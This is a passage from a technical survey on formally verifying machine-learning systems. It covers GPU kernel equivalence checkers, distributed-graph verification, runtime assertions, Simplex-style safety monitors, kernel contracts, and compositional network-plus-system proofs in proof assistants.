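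*RESOLVE*, published a month before *LARK*, describes direct verification of optimised production kernels as impractical because GPUs change faster than formal models of them. *LARK*'s nine successes weaken that claim but don't refute it. *RESOLVE* instead has agents simplify the kernel and write a version suited to proof, then uses bitwise testing to connect the two. Neither *LARK* nor Volta handles the asynchronous instructions that the fastest kernels on recent NVIDIA GPUs use. *Racer* and *SentryWard*, which both appeared in autumn 2026, address some of these instructions.

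### What exact arithmetic leaves out

Both Volta and *LARK* treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Driscoll and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a checker that modelled rounding faithfully would reject many useful optimisations, and that contrived inputs make worst-case bounds on the rounding error too large to be of much use to engineers.

Volta proves the two softmax formulas equivalent, but they can give different results in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose both scores are 100. The plain version computes exp(100), about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. It therefore divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". The FlashAttention version subtracts 100 from each score first and correctly returns 0.5.

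Volta also treats a conversion between floating-point widths as no change, so a kernel that keeps its running total in 16 bits can pass as equivalent to one that uses 32 bits, even though the largest 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504.

*LARK* explicitly makes no claims about rounding, overflow or quantization (conversion to lower-precision numbers). It rejects kernels with 8-bit numbers, so it can't check the dot product. Even if it accepted them, it would miss an overflow in the accumulator because it models integers as having no upper limit. To cover floating-point behaviour, *LARK* runs a separate test on a GPU and reports the tolerance next to the theorem. Operators can also enforce tolerances while a system is in use, as the next section explains.

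*LARK* also states that it doesn't guarantee safety from out-of-bounds memory access, a gap unrelated to arithmetic. Its model gives every program unlimited memory, and its theorem concerns only the declared output region. *LARK* notes that the theorem does not cover writes outside the declared regions. A kernel could therefore compute the right matrix, write one extra number past the end of it and still be certified. On a real GPU, that number might overwrite part of another request's data. A bounded check of memory accesses, or Volta's check of array limits, would complement the *LARK* proof.

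### Models split across many processors

Kernel checkers compare single operations. A large model contains many thousands of operations, and splitting the model across processors adds steps that exchange and combine partial results.

Suppose 32 processors split a dot product of 14,336 terms. Each one multiplies and adds 448 terms, and an operation called all-reduce then adds the 32 partial sums and gives every processor the total. If the programmer leaves out the all-reduce, the program continues without crashing, but each processor has a number of the right type and shape with the wrong value.

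*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, which looks for such faults in the computation graph. Scalify starts from two graphs of the same model, one for a single processor and one for many, and records how their inputs correspond. It then applies a set of rules to the operations. Under one rule, if both inputs to a product are split along the summed dimension, each processor holds a partial result. Under another, an all-reduce turns partial results into the full one.

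Scalify also uses equality saturation, a technique that applies every available rewriting rule and keeps all the resulting forms in one data structure. It verifies the model if the outputs of the two graphs end up in the same group of equal expressions. If they don't, Scalify reports operations it could not match despite matching all their inputs, along with the corresponding lines of code, which are usually close to the fault.

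One fault the researchers describe came from Amazon's software for running language models on its own chips. After the attention step, the code put two dimensions of an array in the wrong order. The result had the expected shape, so no error appeared, but the numbers were in the wrong places. The developers took a long time to find the cause, which they fixed by swapping the dimensions and adding a transpose.

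Scalify verified the 126-layer Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. The time doesn't depend on the size of the arrays, because larger arrays don't add operations to the graph. Scalify also reuses its results for repeated layers. It found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's frameworks and detected 17 of the 19 known bugs that the researchers reproduced.

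Scalify assumes that each operation in the graph does what its name implies, so it would not detect a faulty kernel. Its conclusions also depend on 25 general rules, which the developers wrote by hand in about 6,500 lines of code. Zulkifli and colleagues' claim that a verified result eliminates software bugs as an explanation for poor performance, leaving numerical errors and hardware faults, is therefore too strong. Scalify can also fail to match two equivalent graphs, because it checks one layer at a time.

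The Scalify experiments covered models in use. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with training, checking that a plan for dividing the work agrees with a logical description of the model. Lu, Miao and colleagues verified the training plans of Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). TrainVerify uses an SMT solver to reason about individual array elements and shrinks the arrays to keep the problem manageable. According to Zulkifli and colleagues, it can still take days on the largest models.

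### Original and compressed networks

Quantization and pruning, which removes connections that contribute little, both change a network's weights. The new network computes a different function, so the two cannot be expected to be equal, even over the real numbers. For this reason, Kleine Büning (2022) introduced weaker notions of equivalence in *Formal Verification of Industrial Software and Neural Networks*. One method encodes both networks as an optimisation problem and searches a region of inputs for the largest difference between their outputs. If that difference is within the tolerance, the networks are equivalent on that region. Otherwise, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

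Bounding each network separately works badly. Recall the example network from the previous section:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from −2 to 2

Suppose compression changes the first neuron's weight from 1 to 0.99. Interval bounds place the original output between −1 and 3 and the new one between −1 and 2.98, which only shows that the outputs differ by at most 4. Differential verification tracks the difference directly. The first neuron's input changes by 0.01x, which is at most 0.02 in magnitude, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The second neuron doesn't change, so the two outputs differ by at most 0.02.

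Most such proofs cover small regions around chosen inputs. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, propose a property that can cover large parts of the input space. It requires the original and compressed networks to agree on the class wherever the original is sufficiently confident. This excludes near-ties, where a small numerical change can reverse the answer, but it also leaves the compressed network unconstrained on those inputs, some of which may matter a great deal in use.

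*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof when verifying the new one. More of these parts carried over to quantized networks than to pruned ones, probably because quantization leaves most neurons active or inactive on the same inputs as before. Running times were disappointing, which *MUC-G4* attributes largely to its conventional linear-programming solver.

### Circuits

Chip designers face the same problem when they revise a circuit to use less area or power. Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CKTFORMALIZER*, describe an AI agent that designs circuits in a language embedded in Lean. For an original and a revised circuit, the theorem to prove is:

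for all x and t, H(x, t) → orig(x, t) = revised(x, t)

Here x is any stream of inputs, t is any clock cycle, and H stands for assumptions such as how the circuit starts up. Circuits work on fixed numbers of bits, so the equality is bitwise. The theorem covers runs of any length.

In a trial on 30 small problems, the agent wrote a circuit, a specification and a proof that they agree. Lean accepted 16 proofs when the agent had to write everything in one attempt, and 19 when it could see the remaining proof goals after each step. In a separate experiment, the agent reduced the area of one circuit by 58.6%. That experiment checked revised designs by compiling, simulating and synthesising them, without proving them equivalent to the original.

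The proofs cover the Lean description of a circuit, but manufacturing starts from a translation of that description into the hardware language SystemVerilog. Xiong and colleagues therefore check the translated circuit separately. This check is justified because a divider and a memory circuit passed Lean's type checks but failed in simulation.

### When both versions are wrong

An equivalence proof transfers whatever is true of one version to the other, including its faults. If the fast dot product runs on a newer processor, which adds pairs of products exactly, it agrees with the reference loop for every length. On the 65,794-term input described earlier, both versions overflow and return the same positive number, although the true sum is negative. The equivalence check still passes because the two results are bitwise identical.

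The same problem probably occurred in the circuit trial. In the one-attempt setting, Lean accepted 16 proofs, but only 15 designs passed simulation against the benchmark's tests. At least one circuit therefore matched its specification but failed the tests. Either the agent misunderstood the task in the same way when writing the specification and the circuit, or the translation into SystemVerilog introduced the fault.

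Two versions are most likely to share an error when one comes from the other or the same author wrote both. If the PyTorch code for a model uses the wrong attention setting, *LARK* can certify a kernel that reproduces the mistake. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) reduces this risk by comparing implementations of the same model from different frameworks, whose developers are less likely to have made the same error. Such a comparison could expose errors like the misused attention setting that degraded Gemma 3.

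For the dot product, the remedy is to prove that the reference itself does not overflow. The loop invariant from the previous section proves this for up to 65,793 terms, and the equivalence proof extends the result to the fast version.

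## Assertions and monitors at run time

The equivalence proof for the fast dot product requires that no activation exceeds 127 on an older processor, and the overflow proof requires that n is at most 65,793. Each proof covers every input that meets its condition but can't show that the next input will. A runtime assertion tests such a condition during execution and triggers a defined response if the test fails. A monitor is a component that runs such tests continuously, often for a whole server or vehicle.

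Engineers can't check some assumptions before a system runs. A sensor may drift out of its stated range, a model file may contain a layer of an unexpected shape, or a processor may compute wrongly, which no proof about source code covers. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a training run of Meta's Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs in which silent data corruption caused six interruptions in 54 days.

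As a simple hardware assertion, the server would run the fast dot product at start-up on the two-term counterexample from the first section. If the answer is wrong, the server must either keep activations at or below 127 or use the reference loop. This check detects the known fault, but one correct answer doesn't prove that the processor is sound.

A passing assertion covers only the current run, and it can test only what the program can observe. After the accumulator wraps around, the wrong total looks like any other result, so a check on the output would have to recompute the sum with more bits. It is even harder to test whether a perception network has missed a pedestrian, because the program has no correct answer to compare with unless another sensor supplies one. Detecting a violation helps only if the system can still respond safely.

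### Turning a proof's assumption into an assertion

The design has four steps, shown here for the length n.

The assertion should test exactly the condition that the overflow proof assumes, n ≤ 65,793, on the value the kernel will receive. Unlike the faulty loader described earlier, it must read the length of every layer. It accepts a layer of 20,000 terms, which the kernel can handle, and rejects one of 65,794. If another proof relies on the loader's stricter limit of 14,336, that limit needs its own assertion.

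The lengths are fixed once the model is in memory, so one check per weight matrix at loading time is enough. For a model with 126 layers and a dozen matrices in each, this takes about 1,500 comparisons per load. If the server can replace a layer later, the check must run again.

Activations change with every request, so where they are checked affects the amount of computation much more. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 14,336 activations by a matrix with 4,096 rows. Checking the activations before the multiplication takes 14,336 comparisons, or one for every 4,096 products. The same check inside the dot-product function would repeat for every row and take one comparison per product.

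When a check fails, the server can reject the input, fall back to a simpler verified component, or stop. Rejecting the model file works well when n is too large, because no user is waiting for an answer yet. For an activation of 200 on an older processor, the server can use the reference loop, which is slower but correct. Clipping the activation to 127 would satisfy the assertion but change the answer. Stopping the server would be worse, because anyone able to send a request that fails the check could shut down the service.

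**Showing that the response comes in time.** Here the check runs before the calculation, so it's enough to prove that no path through the program reaches the kernel without passing the check, which a code verifier can do. The result no longer depends on the model file, because the program either refuses to load a file or computes its dot products without overflow.

### Assertions missing from the release build

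That proof applies to a program that contains the check, but the program users run may not contain it. In C and C++, the standard `assert` is removed when the build defines `NDEBUG`, as common release configurations do. Python drops `assert` statements when started with the `-O` option. Rust keeps `assert!` in release builds but disables `debug_assert!` in them by default.

With default settings, a Rust debug build also stops when the accumulator overflows, whereas a release build wraps around and continues. A developer who tests only the debug build could see the 65,794-term input stop the program and wrongly conclude that users are protected.

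Developers remove assertions to save time, which makes sense for a test inside an inner loop. But the check on n takes almost no time, so it should be an ordinary condition that rejects the file in every build. Another mistake is to put necessary work inside an assertion, such as a call that loads a layer and returns a success code, because the release build then skips the loading as well as the test. Developers can catch both mistakes by giving the release program a model file with a 65,794-term layer and confirming that it rejects the file.

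### The Simplex architecture

Falling back to a simpler verified component is the basis of the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that it began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. It has three parts:

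- a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and comes with no guarantee
- a safe controller, simple enough to verify, which may do no more than bring the system to a halt
- a monitor that chooses which of the two is in control.

The safety proof covers the safe controller and the monitor and assumes the network can output anything. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the network's authority without making the network verifiable. The dot product fits the same pattern, with the fast kernel as the high-performance part and the reference loop as the safe one.

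The monitor must also decide when to return control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. If the thresholds for taking control and giving it back are the same, small fluctuations can make the system switch rapidly between controllers, so designers usually require an extra margin before switching back.

A safe controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to a stable condition. If engineers can certify only a small part of that region, the monitor must switch from the network to the safe controller in many situations that were still recoverable. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for mobile robots by computing the region for the current context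 and choosing among several safe controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when it supervised a controller that had learned by imitation.

For some networks, the switching rule can be an exact list. A Safety Net, examined in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), suits a network that compresses a large table of known correct outputs. Engineers store every input the network gets wrong in a lookup table, which supplies the correct output instead. This makes even a very poor network safe, but the lookup table has to be larger. The method needs the correct answers in advance, so it doesn't work for camera images.

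### Switching early enough

A vehicle keeps moving while its monitor computes. For example, a car approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s per second, needs 10 m to stop. Its monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the network can accelerate the car by up to 2 m/s per second between checks.

Suppose the monitor brakes only when the gap falls to 10 m. A check at 10.5 m does not trigger braking. By the next check, the car may have covered 1.01 m and reached 10.2 m/s, leaving 9.49 m when it needs about 10.4 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s, even though the monitor and the brakes both worked as designed.

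The monitor must allow for the worst the network can do before the next check. With gap d, speed v, maximum acceleration a, braking rate b and checking interval τ, the network may stay in control only if:

d ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the stopping distance from the speed reached by then. In the example the limit is about 11.4 m. If the test passes, the car can still stop at the next check, whatever the network does. If it fails, the car can still stop now. By induction over the checks, it is therefore an invariant that the gap is at least the stopping distance. Delays in the sensors or brakes would add further terms.

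An aircraft rarely has such a simple formula. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead simulate a backup manoeuvre from the current state x during flight. Their test is that the following number is not negative:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

Here φ_b(θ, x) is the state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function h is negative when the aircraft breaks a limit, such as a minimum altitude. The function h_b is non-negative in a small set of states, such as level flight, where the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. The test passes if the manoeuvre breaks no limit for T seconds and ends in that set. A theorem then guarantees that the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe from x onward. In the car example, h is the gap, the backup manoeuvre is full braking, and the final set contains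 the states in which the car has stopped short of the obstacle.

Their system gradually blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region. In March 2026 they reported 14 test scenarios over five flights on a modified F-16, with limits on altitude, position and acceleration. All the limits held, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is good evidence that the intervention works on a real, fast aircraft. However, the system supervised a human pilot in these tests, and the theorem assumes that the equations of motion describe the aircraft correctly.

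### Monitors generated from proofs

The car's formula also assumes a braking rate. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 3 m/s every second. From 10.2 m/s it would then need about 17 m to stop, and the monitor would switch too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that any model of a physical system deviates from the real world, and that a proof about the model applies only if the real system fits it.

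ModelPlex turns that requirement into a test. It starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that include differential equations. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the form of the theorem:

A → [α*] S

If A holds at the start, S holds after any number of repetitions of α, where α is one round of control decisions and physical motion. At run time, the monitor checks whether the model allows a run of α that leads from x, the values before a step, to x⁺, the values after it. The theorem prover KeYmaera X converts this check into arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly, and proves the conversion correct.

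*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) has a small example. A car must keep its position p above zero, and its controller sets a velocity that may last for up to T seconds. The monitor for the controller is:

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

The controller may not change the recorded position, must choose a velocity that keeps the car's position above zero until the next decision, and must reset the timer t. With p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s, the monitor accepts −15 m/s and rejects −25 m/s, which would take the car to −2.5 m. The monitor uses only values from before and after the decision, so the controller can be a neural network of any size.

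Mitsch and Platzer call the arrangement "Simplex for Models" in their slides. In an ordinary Simplex system, an engineer designs the switching rule for each application. ModelPlex derives the rule from the safety proof and can also test whether the physical motion matched the model. It can detect a mismatch in the motion only after it has happened, so the fallback is provably safe only if the deviation is bounded. On the wet road, measuring the weak brakes for the first time during an emergency stop is too late.

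The generated formula uses exact real numbers, but the computer that evaluates it rounds. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) handle this by computing with intervals that contain the exact values. They generate source code for the monitor and its fallback, then compile it with CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The safety theorem then extends to the executable program if the environment behaves as the model requires. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes using such monitors to contain controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (October 2026) applied a similar combination of verification and monitoring to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles.

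### The aircraft-taxiing study and its successors

Perception networks are harder to monitor because the true state is unknown. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design that addresses this problem, from a project by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-systems manufacturer, with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and this estimate guides the steering. The aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway and avoid unnecessary stops.

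Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One integrates velocity from GPS, one finds the painted line with standard image processing, and one integrates measured acceleration. A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager predicts where the aircraft would stop and issues a normal, slow or halt command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft halts less often.

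The project combined both monitors and levels of verification. The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and used AGREE to check the contracts between components.

The team tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One network, trained only on morning images, guided the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another, trained only on afternoon images, guided it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. Cofer's slides present these as individual demonstrations and give no rates of missed or unnecessary interventions, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

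The monitors also depend on one another. The image-processing estimate resets the GPS position, and the acceleration monitor starts from whichever of those two estimates is better. A misread line could therefore corrupt all three. (A later section covers how independently two channels can be expected to fail.) Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, partly because stopping is usually safe on the ground.

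An aircraft needs a backup that can keep it flying. In the collision-avoidance system mentioned in the first section, the monitor predicts the aircraft's path under the neural planner and under a conventional one, compares both with the other aircraft's predicted path, and selects a plan. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists tests with a deliberately defective network and a moving storm. The team also analysed the network with the verifier Marabou and found that the network did not always turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. Offline verification identified a specific fault for the monitor to cover. Cofer reports a later flight demonstration in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*.

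Later taxiing studies address uncertainty in the network's estimate more directly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the aircraft's position and heading into 15 discrete states. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single estimate with a set of states likely to contain the true one, so a safety check can consider every state in the set. The stated likelihood holds only if conditions resemble those in the calibration data. This requirement would not be met if the network were trained in morning conditions and used in the afternoon.

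*GUARDIAN* (2026) considers an attacker who slightly alters the camera image. It combines a neural network verifier with reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s without a filter, small alterations could push the aircraft outside its safe limits. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex arrangement to the perception software and lets the learned and verified parts cooperate. It favours different algorithms or sensors over identical copies, because copies of a network share its faults.

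### Kernel contracts in service

The equivalence checkers in the previous section treat GPU arithmetic as exact, so rounding must be controlled another way. Two proposals from 2026 control it with kernel contracts, which specify how far a kernel's results may differ from a reference. These contracts are separate from the component contracts that designers check before the code exists.

Veit mainly proposes a language for writing down the limits. A contract has eight parts: an identifier, the operations covered, conditions on the inputs, the required relation to a reference, the tolerance, the reference itself, a measurement procedure and the pattern that indicates a violation. For example, the contract for an attention kernel that uses 16-bit numbers allows a relative error of up to 0.1% against a 32-bit reference, measured on 1,024 random inputs for each array size. Passing this test is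 evidence from samples, and Veit does not present it as a proof.

Veit also requires each contract to come with a faulty kernel that passes basic tests but fails the contract, to guard against a measurement too weak to detect anything. Tolerances should follow from the number format and the intended use, because meeting a limit copied from an existing kernel's measured error would only show that a new kernel is no worse than the existing one. Veit only sketches this derivation for the attention example with 8-bit numbers. The tolerance there is 0.5%, although a single rounding in that format can change a number by about 6%.

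Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, use the limits to make decisions in a running service. Each clause of their contract has a measurement, a limit, the group of prompts it applies to and a severity level. At level 1 the service logs the violation. At level 2 it sends the affected group of prompts to a more precise kernel, and at level 3 it returns to the reference kernel.

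Seven configurations of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were compared with a 32-bit reference on 500 questions. One clause requires that, for at least 85% of the prompts in every group, the two kernels' probabilities differ by no more than roughly 5% on average over possible next words. The last group below contains the 62 near-ties, where the reference's two highest scores were less than 0.5 apart. FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 keeps fewer digits.

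| Configuration | First word changed | Over the limit, all prompts | Over the limit, near-ties | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FP16 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | use |
| Hugging Face, FP16 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | use, log slow requests |
| vLLM, BF16, batches of 50 | 1.4% | 9.4% | 27.4% | more precise kernel for some prompts |
| vLLM, BF16, one at a time | 1.2% | 11.2% | 32.3% | more precise kernel for some prompts |
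| Hugging Face, BF16 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 33.9% | more precise kernel for some prompts |
| Hugging Face, BF16 with 8-bit weights | 4.4% | 46.8% | 90.3% | return to reference |
| Hugging Face, BF16 with unfused attention | 7.4% | 57.2% | 93.5% | return to reference |

The three ordinary BF16 configurations pass on the full set and fail on the near-ties, so an average over all prompts would have hidden the problem. As the previous section explained, a small numerical difference can reverse a near-tie. A lemma makes this precise. Let ε be the list of differences between the two kernels' scores, one for each possible word. The highest-scoring word can't change if:

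max(ε) − min(ε) < the gap between the reference's two highest scores

The same argument applies to the gap in the fast kernel's own scores, so a server could accept the fast kernel's answer whenever that gap exceeds a known bound on the differences, and run the reference kernel only for the rest. This check would be an assertion in the strict sense, tested on every answer before the user receives it. Wu and Xu suggest routing by this gap during generation as an extension, but they measured the differences on samples and did not prove a bound. For vLLM with BF16 in batches of 50, no score changed by more than 0.668 on any of the 500 prompts, which suggests a threshold of about 1.34. The median gap was 2.31, so most prompts would probably stay on the fast kernel. Scores on a different prompt could still change by more than 0.668.

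The proposed service works more coarsely. It replays a sample of requests on the reference kernel, computes a health score over a recent period and changes the routing when the score falls. Each comparison needs an extra run of the model, so sampling limits the added computation, but users may already have received some of the answers that revealed the violation. The experiments tested the decisions made before deployment and covered only the first generated word of short prompts, on one model and one type of GPU, so it is still unknown how well the live routing would work.

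## Joining the results into one system-level theorem

A proof about a network, a proof about code and an assertion on live inputs are separate results, but users depend on the system that contains all three. For some small systems, researchers have joined such results into one theorem about the whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) does this with proof assistants.

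### The composition rule

Let N be a trained network, S the ordinary software that calls it, and W a model of the physical world. The whole system is then W(S(N)). Let Φ be the property that the system must have, and ψ a property of the network alone. The rule requires two proofs:

Network proof: ψ(N)

System proof: for every function f, ψ(f) → Φ(W(S(f)))

Substituting N for f gives Φ(W(S(N))), which is the claim about the whole system. This is the assume-guarantee rule again, with the network as one component and ψ as the assumption about it.

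A neural network verifier proves the network's properties, using the bounding methods described earlier. A proof assistant then proves the system's properties, usually by induction over time, so that the proof covers runs of any length. Neither tool could easily do both jobs. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. Other tools analyse the network and the physics together, but their guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred time steps.

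The system proof holds for every function that satisfies ψ, so it remains valid when the owner retrains or replaces the network. The network proof depends on the network's weights, so a verifier has to repeat it each time they change.

### The car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues take their main example from a 1990 paper by Boyer, Green and Moore about a car with a conventional controller, which they replace with a neural network. Imandra, the company behind the prover of the same name, uses the original version in its documentation.

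The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a wind blows from the side. Let p be the car's distance from the centre line, v its own sideways velocity and w the wind speed. All three start at zero. At each time step they change as follows:

w′ = w + a, where |a| ≤ 1

p′ = p + v + w′

x₀ = p′ + e′, where |e′| ≤ 0.25

v′ = v + c(x₀, x₁)

Here a is the change in the wind, x₀ is the new sensor reading, and e′ is its error. The previous reading was x₁ = p + e, with the same limit on its error e. The network c receives both readings and outputs a change in velocity. The system property Φ is that the car never leaves the road, so p must stay between −3 and 3. The network property ψ is:

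if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The difference x₀ − x₁ estimates how far the car moved in the last step. If the car moves by the same amount again, it will be at about 2x₀ − x₁. The network must cancel this predicted position to within 1.25 metres. The formula c = x₁ − 2x₀ would cancel it exactly, so ψ is achievable, with some room for error.

The system proof uses the invariant |p| < 3 and |p + v + w| < 2.

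1. At the start every quantity is zero, so the invariant holds.
2. The new position is p′ = (p + v + w) + a. Its size is less than 2 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road.
3. The old and new positions are both within 3, so both readings are within 3.25, and ψ applies.
4. Because v + w′ = p′ − p, the new sum is p′ + v′ + w′ = c + 2p′ − p. Replacing the positions with sensor readings gives (c + 2x₀ − x₁) − 2e′ + e. The three parts are at most 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, and the first is strictly less than its limit, so the sum stays below 2. The invariant holds again.

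By induction, the car stays on the road forever. The same argument works for other numbers. If the network may be off by τ, the sensor by ε and the wind by δ, and the road extends H to each side, the proof needs:

τ + 3ε + δ ≤ H

In the example, 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, which leaves no margin. A worse sensor, with an error of up to 0.3, would reduce the network's allowance to 1.1 and widen the range of readings to 3.3. Both proofs would then need repeating because ψ would change.

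The model limits how fast the wind speed can change, but not the wind speed itself. After 1,000 steps the wind could blow at 1,000 metres per second, and the modelled car would still hold its course, because the model doesn't limit the car's sideways velocity either. A realistic model would need limits on both.

### Four proof assistants and a medical device

Daggitt and colleagues link the two proofs with Vehicle, a language in which engineers write ψ once. Its compiler translates ψ into a training objective for the network, queries for the neural network verifier Marabou, and a statement that a proof assistant can import. Without such a tool, engineers would write the property three times and check by hand whether the versions agree.

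The researchers proved the crosswind theorem in four proof assistants. In each one, they represented the network as a function with no visible definition and used ψ as a fact that the assistant doesn't prove itself.

| Proof assistant | How ψ enters the proof | Can detect a changed network file |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | A macro asks Vehicle whether verification succeeded | yes |
| Rocq | An axiom | yes |
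| Isabelle/HOL | An assumption that applies only within a named context | no |
| Imandra | An axiom | no |

The trusted base therefore includes Marabou and Vehicle's compiler as well as the proof assistant. Proof certificates could remove Marabou from it. Daggitt and colleagues plan to use Imandra's verified checker for Marabou's proofs, but they have not yet connected it.

Their second system is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The property Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. This is harder than the crosswind problem because the concentration changes continuously. After a dose D, it rises and then decays:

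C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt))

The constants kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The peak comes at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ). The property ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stay within the limit.

The system proof is by induction on the number of doses. It assumes that the time between doses is at least the time to the peak, so the drug from earlier doses is already declining when the next dose arrives. The total concentration therefore never exceeds the sum that ψ limits. With the paper's example values (kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30), each unit of dose adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration. At a concentration of 20, the network may give at most about 240 units.

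The proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq, which has libraries for derivatives and numerical bounds on exponentials. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. They built the network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, to show that some network satisfies ψ, so the proof is a demonstration of the method. The theorem covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it. It also assumes that the device knows the patient's true concentration.

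### An earlier join on paper

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, had already combined a network proof with a system proof. They start from a ModelPlex monitor, derived from a KeYmaera X proof. Instead of running it, they prove in advance that the network would always pass it:

invariant(x) → monitor(x, N(x))

This formula is their ψ. For the simple car in the previous section, whose position p must stay above zero, it becomes p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the velocity the network outputs. A theorem in the paper shows that if a sound verifier proves ψ, the safety guarantee also holds for the system with the network in it.

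Daggitt and colleagues point out that people carry out this last step with pen and paper. The theorem is general and rigorous, but no program checks that the verifier received the formula KeYmaera X needs. One advantage of the earlier method is that its verifier handles products and powers of variables. A car's stopping distance, for example, depends on the square of its speed. Marabou can't express that square, and Vehicle currently reports an error for a specification that contains one.

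Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. They considered eight cases, one for each previous advisory, with the other aircraft in level flight. The networks were safe in two and unsafe in six. In one counterexample, the network advised the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

A system proof can still be useful when the network proof fails. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* tested a network that drives behind another car. When the front car braked hard, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs. Using the condition from the system proof as a runtime monitor stopped the crashes. A second trained network had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions of unsafe inputs. Simulations started from those regions with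 the simulator's ordinary traffic produced 4,852 crashes.

### Conditions for a valid join

Mistakes are more likely in what the symbols refer to than in the composition rule, which is simple logic. Both proofs must use the same specification, weights, units, preprocessing and arithmetic, and every remaining assumption must be established.

The results being joined must use the same specification. In the car-following study, the written specification defined "brake" as an action that always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15. The safety proof did not apply to networks trained with those settings, so the researchers trained new ones with direct control of the brakes.

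A much smaller mismatch appears in the medical example. The system proof assumes that a patient whose concentration is exactly at the limit receives no more of the drug. The generated Rocq file in the paper's appendix instead states that the dose is always positive, and that it stays below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. The concentration could therefore exceed the limit of 30 by about 0.00004. The excess has no medical importance, but the two statements, as printed, don't fit together.

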